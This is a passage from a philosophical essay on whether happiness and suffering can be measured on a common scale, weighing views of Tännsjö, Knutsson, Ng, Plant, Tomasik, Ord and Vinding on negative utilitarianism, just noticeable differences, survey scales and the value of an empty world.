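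In *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (1998), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö keeps Edgeworth's idea but makes the unit smaller. Suppose a person notices no difference between states A and B, and none between B and C, but finds C noticeably worse than A. If only noticeable differences count, A is exactly as good as B, and B exactly as good as C, yet A is better than C. Tännsjö concludes that B is slightly worse than A and slightly better than C. The person can detect either difference only indirectly, by comparing both states with the third.

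He shows why it matters with the example of a lawn that many people enjoy looking at. One person can take a short cut across it without doing noticeable damage. A second and then a third can follow, and nobody sees any difference from one crossing to the next. But after the third crossing, the lawn looks noticeably worse than it did before anyone crossed it. If losses that people don't notice count for nothing, each crossing seems to be an improvement, although the result is much worse than no crossings at all.

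Tännsjö therefore takes the smallest of these indirectly noticeable differences as his unit. He accepts what he calls the "ultra repugnant conclusion", that it could be right to torture one person to give each of an enormous number of very happy people a momentary improvement too small to notice. He thinks this seems absurd mainly because we can't imagine very large numbers.

The unit doesn't determine where zero lies on the scale. Tännsjö doesn't need a zero when the same people will exist whatever we do, because he can compare outcomes by adding up gains and losses. He does need one when an act affects who lives or for how long. Like Sidgwick, he puts it where pleasure turns into displeasure, a point he thinks people can be aware of in their own experience. He admits that treating that point as equal in value to feeling nothing at all is a stipulation.

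Knutsson praises Tännsjö for saying clearly what we are supposed to add, but he sees several problems. A fish can't tell anyone which differences it notices. We could still guess at its pain in units of just noticeable differences, but that would be a way of thinking about fish welfare rather than a measurement. When humans report that one state is just noticeably more unpleasant than another, they may be judging how bad it is as well as reporting what they feel.

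Knutsson's last objection is that counting increments may give the wrong answer even when the count is right. If Adam can perceive twice as many increments of displeasure as Bob, he doesn't necessarily suffer twice as much, because he may just make finer distinctions. The same would apply to a future mind designed to notice tiny increments.

Edgeworth thought that maximizing total happiness required giving more means to people with a greater capacity for pleasure. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he built this capacity into the mathematical function representing each individual.

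Tännsjö replies that classical utilitarians should willingly accept that people with finer discrimination count for more. He adds that his smaller unit makes this less unfair. If one person notices two improvements where another notices only one, but the second person's improvement consists of two smaller steps, Tännsjö says both have gained the same amount. Anyone who still counts for less has a poorer capacity for feeling, not a poorer ability to notice feelings, and he thinks a hedonist has no reason to object to that.

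This deals with the case in which Bob feels as much as Adam but notices less of it. It doesn't show that one person's smallest step is as large as another's. Adam and Bob might have equally terrible worst pains, with Adam's range divided into 200 steps and Bob's into 100. Bob's steps would then be twice as large as Adam's on average. Tännsjö stipulates that all the steps have equal moral importance, however many there are.

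Knutsson quotes Tännsjö as writing that hedonistic utilitarians have often prided themselves on having a "purely empirical" criterion of right action. In the next sentence of his book, Tännsjö says that they are mistaken. The two are therefore closer than Knutsson's essay suggests, since both think that the measurement depends partly on values. Tännsjö states his value assumptions once, when he chooses the unit and the zero, and everyone who accepts them then has to count in the same way. Knutsson thinks that every comparison of a pleasure with a pain involves a new value judgement.

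Some economists still use Edgeworth's unit. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) start from the finding that people cannot perceive very small differences, and use the just noticeable difference to compare gains and losses in utility between people. Their approach counters Miller's claim that no one believes in such units, but Knutsson's doubts about Adam and Bob apply to it too.

### Why a hedonometer would not settle it

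Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would continually register how intense a person's pleasure was. Modern writers imagine a hedonometer that reads brain activity.

Knutsson, following the philosopher Lars Bergström, points out that somebody would have to calibrate a hedonometer. Suppose two laboratories have perfect and identical records of Ann's and Ben's brain activity. One counts Ann's pain as 50 units and the other counts it as 100, while both count Ben's pleasure as 75. They disagree about whether the total is positive, and another scan wouldn't help, because they already agree on everything a scan can show. They need a prior view about which brain processes amount to equal quantities of suffering and happiness. A hedonometer would still be useful for applying such a view consistently to new cases.

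Even with an agreed unit, happiness and suffering would be very hard to measure in practice. Knutsson asks how many increments of displeasure a person perceives while burning to death, or an antelope perceives while a predator eats it alive. The philosopher Fred Feldman instead adds up how pleased or displeased someone is about each thing on their mind, such as the smell of roses and a speeding ticket, but he says he wouldn't take the numbers very seriously.

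### Ng's argument from evolution

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that biology supplies what Knutsson says is missing. In *Some conceptual and methodological issues on happiness* (2013), he argues that pleasure and pain evolved to guide choices that instinct doesn't fix in advance. For example, a thirsty animal at a waterhole has to weigh a drink against the risk of an attack. He argues that pleasure and pain can only guide such choices if they work as a "common currency", so they must be measurable in amounts and comparable within and between individuals.

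Knutsson mentions Ng's argument only in a note and doesn't answer it. The argument is a good reply to the suggestion that happiness and suffering are too different to compare, because animals trade one against the other. But the trade-offs might show only how strongly each feeling moves the animal to act. In a case that Tännsjö takes from James Griffin, the dying Freud refused any drug stronger than aspirin because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. We can't infer from his choice how his pain compared with any pleasure.

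The step from one individual to many is weaker still. If all of Ann's pleasures and pains were twice as intense, every trade-off she faces would come out the same, so she would make the same choices and leave as many descendants. Natural selection would therefore not favour either version of Ann, but the total for her and her three friends would change from 1 to −1. Ng could reply that members of a species have similar brains and so probably feel with similar intensity. That seems reasonable for humans, but it helps much less in comparing humans with fish, or with the digital minds that Knutsson also considers, which may have no evolutionary history.

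### Happiness surveys and the missing zero

Plant defends the 0-to-10 scales that researchers use to ask people how happy they are. He asks whether a one-point rise means the same increase in happiness for different people. He argues that people who answer a survey want others to understand them, so they look for the interpretation of the scale that others are most likely to choose. He thinks they take 0 and 10 to be the lowest and highest levels that happiness reaches in practice and treat the points between as equal steps. If so, their answers are comparable, and he finds that the limited evidence supports this.

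Plant says he neither assumes nor argues for a ratio scale, so his hypothesis could be correct without showing whether a population has more happiness than suffering. Suppose the worst suffering is 90 units below neutral and the greatest happiness only 10 units above it. On a 0–10 scale with equal steps between those extremes, each point is worth 10 units and neutral is at 9. Someone who answers 8 is then suffering, whereas the same answer would mean the person is quite happy if the two extremes were equally far from neutral.

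In *An Empirical Study on the Human Condition*, Bruno Contestabile (2022) makes a related complaint about surveys that find more happy people than suffering ones. He argues that researchers who use an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 10 have already given happiness and suffering equal weight.

The steps on a scale of pleasure or pain may also be unequal. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that pleasure and pain vary far more in intensity than the usual scales allow. Those scales imply that the most intense experiences are at most ten times as intense as the mildest. If the worst pain is a thousand times as intense as a mild one, a survey that scores them 10 and 1 greatly understates the worst pain. This would support Tomasik's view that people underestimate extreme suffering. But the claim that one pain is a thousand times as intense as another assumes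 that such ratios are meaningful, which Knutsson doubts.

### Judging outcomes as wholes

People still have to choose between outcomes even if happiness and suffering have no common scale. Some philosophers have tried to develop a version of utilitarianism that needs only rankings. In Joseph Mendola's version, we should improve the worst moment of experience in the world. This puts suffering first without assigning a weight to any suffering. Russell Hardin accepts that we often can't use a theory of this type to decide which policy to adopt.

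Knutsson is more sympathetic to what Bergström calls total comparisons, in which we learn as much as we can about two outcomes, imagine each as a whole, and decide which we prefer without calculating anything. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart described something similar, in which a benevolent person thinks over all the consequences of two acts and asks which set is preferable. Bergström objected that this is hardly utilitarian, because the outcome someone prefers need not be the one with the most happiness. Knutsson replies that if happiness does not come in amounts, no outcome has the most of it, so the person cannot have failed to choose that outcome. Some judgements would still be better than others, since a person can be ill-informed or inconsistent.

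A preference between whole outcomes may also reflect much more than happiness and suffering, as Knutsson himself argued about Holtug's extinction case. Comparing two whole futures requires us to imagine billions of lives at once, which we are bad at.

### Tomasik's numbers

Tomasik prefers to compare happiness and suffering numerically. By Knutsson's account, he considers facts such as what people who have suffered severely report and how brains respond to pain, then makes up numbers for how bad he thinks one experience is compared with how good another is. "It's my party, and I'll use the numbers I want to," Tomasik writes. When he says that a burned human suffers some number of times as much as a burned ant, he means that he cares, or should care, that many times as much about the human.

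The results depend heavily on those choices. If a painful death is −100 and someone sets it against fifty pleasant experiences, the total is −50 when each is worth 1, and +400 when each is worth 10. The choice between the two depends only on the person's values. But because the numbers are stated, a critic can say which one seems wrong. Knutsson adds that the numbers can lead to conclusions that surprise the person who chose them. If Tomasik calculates that one future is better but judges overall that another is, he has to revise either the calculation or the judgement. Someone who only makes total comparisons may never notice the conflict.

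Tomasik is a moral antirealist, meaning he doesn't believe there are moral truths. As Knutsson interprets him, he is therefore trying to bring about the best balance of happiness over suffering as he himself judges it, and inviting others to join him, rather than telling everyone to maximise the balance as they each see it. Knutsson suggests the name "Brian utilitarianism" for this view. When asked for an objective measure, Tomasik answers, "Just ask me. My answer will be objectively measurable." This is true in that a scientist could record his answer, or even the brain activity behind it. But most philosophers who ask how much Chloe is suffering want a fact about her rather than about Tomasik.

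A moral realist could make up numbers in the same way and treat them as estimates that might be wrong. In Tomasik's view, a number can rest on a factual error or conflict with his other judgements, but there is no moral truth for it to match. He can try to persuade someone who assigns very different numbers by describing the suffering more fully or pointing out an inconsistency. If they still disagree, he has no further standard to appeal to.

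## What it means to give suffering more weight, and Toby Ord's objections

If happiness and suffering have no common unit, it is hard to see what giving suffering more weight could mean. Ord raised this problem in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, written for friends who were drawn to negative utilitarianism. He argued that weak negative utilitarianism appears to be incoherent. It suggests a graph with a line that is steeper for suffering than for happiness, and he asks what the horizontal axis measures. He can think of only two answers: how morally good or bad an experience is, or how much it adds to or takes from a person's well-being.

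A weak negative utilitarian can't use the first, because if one unit of suffering is by definition as morally bad as one unit of happiness is good, the two have equal weight and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. The remaining option is well-being. Ord has a separate argument against using it, which he considers the main argument against every form of negative utilitarianism.

### Six people on one axis

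Knutsson (2016) starts from the same graph. The horizontal axis shows how happy or miserable someone is, and the vertical axis how much better or worse this makes the world. A non-negative view is a straight line through zero. For a weak negative view, the line is steeper below zero, or it curves so that each further unit of suffering is worse than the last while each further unit of happiness adds less.

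The graph can distinguish the two views only if three conditions hold. Happiness and suffering must be measurable on the same ratio scale. The amounts must be facts that someone could in principle establish without making value judgements. Because people usually apply these views to groups, the amounts must also be comparable between individuals. Knutsson doubts the second condition in particular, for reasons he gives in his essay on measurement.

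To show what happens without it, he imagines two judges who know all the facts about six people. Ann, Ben and Chloe are suffering, Ann most of all. Dan, Erica and Fred are happy, Fred most of all. The judges agree on this order but place the six at different points on the axis. For example, the first judge might put Ann at −6 and Fred at +6, while the second puts Ann at −9 and Fred at +3. Both count every unit equally, but the first thinks one Fred makes up for one Ann and the second thinks it takes three. Someone else could reach the second judge's verdict by accepting the first judge's figures and multiplying suffering by three. If no fact settles where Ann and Fred belong on the axis, then no fact settles whether the second judge gives suffering extra weight or just thinks there is more of it.

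In Knutsson's example, a person with a non-negative view might say that a researcher's joy at a discovery she has worked towards all her life is as great as the misery of a depressed person about to commit suicide. A person with a weak negative view might answer that only a heroin rush, or a happiness no human has ever felt, could match that misery. Their disagreement is at least partly about values.

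He therefore thinks we should often use "weak negative" as a comparative label for someone who tends to judge suffering more severe, relative to happiness, than another person does. The usual description still fits people who believe in a factual scale. Mayerfeld believes in one and holds that suffering is more bad than happiness is good, so his view really is asymmetric, whereas Tännsjö's is symmetric. The usual description doesn't fit someone who has no idea what a unit of happiness would be, or who judges the far future without measuring anything.

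### Whether "equal weight" is any clearer

Knutsson's main reply to Ord is that saying happiness and suffering have equal weight requires a common unit just as much as saying suffering has more. In 1979, Griffin concluded that he knew of no plausible form of the doctrine that unhappiness matters more than happiness. Knutsson answers that Griffin showed only that it was unclear how the weak form of the doctrine differed from its rival, and that this is as much a problem for the rival view.

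Ord has a partial answer. A classical utilitarian can measure happiness and suffering by their moral value, which makes "equal weight" true by definition and "more weight" a contradiction. The two views then do differ, but the classical utilitarian gains very little from this. On such a scale, someone who would demand a million years of bliss to make up for an hour of torture also gives happiness and suffering equal weight, because the hour of torture counts as a very large amount of suffering. Calling the view symmetrical then gives no information about which trades it allows.

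Knutsson's argument leaves both sides without a factual unit for comparing happiness and suffering, so it doesn't vindicate weak negative views. But traditional utilitarians can no longer claim that their position is the neutral one, from which others depart by adding a weight. Supporters of weak negative views also can't say that everyone sees the same quantities and that their opponents undercount the suffering. They have to argue about particular cases instead, such as the researcher and the depressed person.

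Vinding makes the same reply in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), and adds that Ord overlooked an obvious candidate for the axis, the felt intensity of an experience. If a pain and a pleasure can be equally intense, it is coherent to say that the pain is worse than the pleasure is good. This answers the charge of incoherence even if the assumption that pains and pleasures can be equally intense is false. Vinding himself calls that assumption questionable, and anyone who shares Knutsson's doubts about measurement will reject it.

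In his reply to Ord, Knutsson suggests that a lexical threshold avoids the problem. Someone who says that no amount of happiness can outweigh a certain suffering doesn't seem to need a scale that covers both. He compares this with the claim that some suffering is worse than any amount of heat is good. Nobody would think that claim requires a common unit for suffering and heat. A defender of the threshold can even identify the suffering by pointing to an instance of it.

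This seems right, but pointing at one victim settles only that case. To apply the threshold to a second victim, we need to know whether she suffers at least as badly as the first. That requires a ranking of different people's suffering, though not a ratio scale. The threshold also doesn't cover milder suffering. Knutsson accepts this and says that how milder suffering compares with happiness is a separate question, which may or may not have a good answer.

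### The gym, the bus and the film

Ord next argues from ordinary life, where people go to the gym, work hard to afford nicer food, sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time, and stay to the end of a film when they are very hungry. He says all commonly held theories of well-being allow that trading suffering for happiness in these ways can improve a person's life. If only suffering counts morally, none of these trades can be right.

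Knutsson doubts that these are trades of suffering for happiness. A healthy person who runs for a bus probably doesn't feel bad on the whole. Even if we draw the line so high that the run counts as suffering, it probably also prevents some. Exercise helps prevent poor sleep and ill health, and hard work can lead to a less unpleasant job than the alternatives. Someone who walks out of a film may be annoyed for the rest of the evening at not knowing how it ended. Ord could stipulate that leaving would cause no bad feelings, but in that case Knutsson thinks it is sensible to leave and eat.

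Vinding replies similarly but pays more attention to motives. People may hurry to the theatre because they would be embarrassed to arrive late, and they may go at all only to avoid boredom or looking uncultured. He adds that a trade can be common without being good for anyone, as smoking shows. He also denies that all common theories of well-being support Ord, since Buddhist and Epicurean theories don't.

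These replies show that Ord's examples are poor tests. They also make it hard to imagine a good one, because almost any pleasure prevents some disappointment or boredom. Knutsson suggests a cleaner case, in which a person takes money from a medical company to be made ill for a short time, then spends it on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it is reasonable to call this imprudent. But a traditional utilitarian could easily agree, since the champagne may add less pleasure to an already pleasant evening than the illness takes away. The case would separate the two views only if the happiness were clearly greater than the suffering.

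### When a choice is worse for everyone

Weak negative utilitarians can accept some of these trades, so Ord makes a further argument against them. He imagines that everyone wants to undergo 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, both measured by their contribution to well-being. Everyone would be 5 units better off. But if suffering counts ten times as much morally as happiness, each person's total is 10 − 50 = −40, so allowing the trade would be wrong even though it is in everyone's interest.

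Tännsjö (2015), in *Utilitarianism or Prioritarianism?*, uses a similar case against prioritarians, who also give extra weight to suffering. A patient will die at once without treatment. With it she will live for another year, interrupted by short sessions of painful therapy. Her happiness minus her suffering comes to +100, but with the extra weight the moral value of the year is −1. Tännsjö gives only these two totals, but 300 units of happiness and 200 of suffering would produce them if suffering had a weight of 1.505 (300 − 200 × 1.505 = −1). On this view, doctors who saved her would have wasted their resources even if nobody else needed them. If they could use those resources to give an extremely happy person a few more minutes of life, they should do that and let the patient die.

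A smaller weight avoids this conflict for the patient, but not in every case. At a weight of 1.1, her year is worth 300 − 220 = +80 morally. But a year with 210 units of happiness and 200 of suffering would be worth +10 to the person living it and −10 morally. Any weight above 1 creates this conflict for some possible lives, namely those with more happiness than suffering but less happiness than suffering multiplied by the weight.

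Knutsson sees two ways to avoid this problem. One is to say that suffering is also worse for the individual than happiness is good for her. In an appendix to his essay on weak negative views, he distinguishes two steps, one from a person's feelings to her well-being and one from her well-being to the value of the world, and asks at which step suffering gets its extra weight. The answer makes a large difference in the case of Tännsjö's patient.

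| Where suffering gets its extra weight | Value of the year for the patient | Value of the year for the world |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | +100 | +100 |
| From well-being to the value of the world | +100 | −1 |
| From feelings to well-being | −1 | −1 |

Ord and Tännsjö's objection applies to the second row. The third row involves no conflict, because the year isn't worth living for the patient either. Vinding uses the same reasoning to defend the view Ord criticises. This defence works only if all the extra weight is added at the first step, because any weight added at the second would bring the conflict back for some other patient.

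Tännsjö objects that this way out requires a new notion of prudence, since being prudent ordinarily means getting as much happiness as possible into one's own life. A pain of −1 that counts as −2 doesn't hurt any more than before. Tännsjö admits that this appeal to ordinary language is not a very strong argument, and Knutsson considers his reasons weak. A more serious problem is that the patient may understand exactly what the year will be like and still want it. A defender of the third row has to say that she is mistaken about her own good. Knutsson's example of such a view also measures happiness and suffering in just noticeable differences, though he tends to doubt that the two can share a scale.

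Knutsson's other way to avoid Ord's objection is to deny that anything has value for an individual. On this view, there are processes in people's brains and claims about which of them we should reduce or promote. Nothing can then be worse for everyone, because nothing is better or worse for anyone. But Ord could restate his case in terms of what people want, since everyone in it wants the trade. Denying value for individuals would also weaken much of the argument for putting suffering first, which rests on how bad torture is for the person who undergoes it. Knutsson says people would normally come to either position for other reasons, and that avoiding Ord's objection is a bonus.

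Vinding replies differently, by treating each moment of consciousness as having its own interests. The five moments of suffering are then bad for whoever is suffering at the time, and it isn't obvious that happiness at ten other moments makes up for them. But a painless week after a painful hour at the dentist doesn't compensate whoever suffers during that hour either, and Vinding would surely recommend the dentist. He also needs to claim that a moment without happiness isn't bad for whoever is conscious at that moment, which is close to what Ord disputes.

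Vinding also reverses Ord's case. Suppose everyone would rather forgo great pleasure than endure intense suffering, although a classical utilitarian calculates that the pleasure is twice as large. Classical utilitarianism then implies that they should accept a trade that none of them wants. This is a good reply to the complaint that only negative utilitarians override people's judgements about their own lives. Knutsson likewise points out that every form of utilitarianism does so unless it defines well-being by what people want. Vinding's reply doesn't help with Tännsjö's patient, however, if she wants to live.

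### The empty world and the denial of positive value

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would be right to destroy the world painlessly, since nobody could suffer afterwards. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism similarly implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total well-being was even slightly greater. Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, concedes that many common objections to it have counterparts that apply to traditional utilitarianism, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson*. That removes a reason to prefer the traditional view, but it doesn't answer someone who rejects both. In his 2016 essay on empty worlds, Knutsson rejects violence and asks only how an empty world could be better than a populated one. Someone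 might think that the past has been worse than nothing, that no later good can make up for horrors that will almost certainly happen soon, or that no world, however blissful, could be better than an empty one. A person can hold the first view without the others. Parfit thought it might be enough that the future could turn out to be worth it, and that we could leave the decision to our descendants. Knutsson answers that many children will die terribly before they can consent to anything, and that the longer humanity lasts, the greater the risk that it causes something far worse than emptiness. He concludes that we should work to make the future less bad instead of trying to ensure that humanity survives. Parfit could reply that the extra time also allows for a very good future, and Knutsson doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is.

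By 2023 Knutsson had accepted the strongest of these claims. In *My moral view*, he denies that anything has positive value and writes that an empty world is the best possible one. He still thinks we should make people happier, by which he means reducing their boredom, loneliness, discomfort and other troubles. He prefers to speak of "better" and "worse", because he doesn't understand what it would mean for something to be better than flawless.

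If he is right, there is no exchange rate between happiness and suffering to argue about. Tännsjö's patient has 200 units of suffering ahead of her and nothing to offset it, so the year is bad for her as well as for the world. This doesn't remove every problem of measurement, though. Knutsson says it is worse when more individuals suffer, and when their suffering is more severe or lasts longer. To choose between a few people in agony and many in moderate pain, we would still have to compare their suffering.

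Ord had already called it "crazy" to say that happiness contributes nothing to a person's well-being. He imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, whose inhabitants are about to lose nearly everything good in it and be left with muzak and potatoes. If only suffering matters, it makes no difference whether anyone prevents this. Vinding replies that words like "threat" and "lose" make us imagine disappointed people, although nobody in the example is supposed to mind. He suggests choosing which of the two worlds to create from nothing. This is a fairer test, and it makes the potato world look less terrible, but many people would still choose the utopia.

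They would do so because they find some experiences plainly good. A standard example, from the philosopher Tim O'Keefe, is a person who is warm, full and not thirsty, and then eats a delicious chocolate. She seems to go from feeling fine to feeling better than fine. Knutsson (2022), in a draft called *Undisturbedness as the hedonic ceiling*, answers that she probably wasn't free of all disturbance to begin with, so the chocolate might please her by relieving something. He lists well over a hundred feelings that a fully undisturbed person would lack, from grief and envy to restlessness. Whenever he attends to his own experience, he says, he finds at least one bodily disturbance, such as discomfort or pressure, and at least one mental one, such as boredom. These seem to him substantial, for example a serious discontentment with some aspect of the world. People who notice nothing may have grown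 used to such feelings or may be poor observers of their own minds.

Knutsson aims only to show that his idea is hard to refute, and he does show that the chocolate example doesn't refute it. But his argument depends on distrusting people who say that nothing was bothering them, while accepting his own report that even the best moments of his life felt mainly like relief. He cites the view that we should give more weight to people who report an experience than to people who deny having it. This supports people who report disturbances, but it also supports people who say they have felt something better than the absence of trouble, against Knutsson, who says he never has. He grants in *My moral view* that he may have missed pleasures that others know, and in his 2019 paper he traces the disagreement to fundamental judgements about what to call an experience, on which he is "unsure what more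 can be said".
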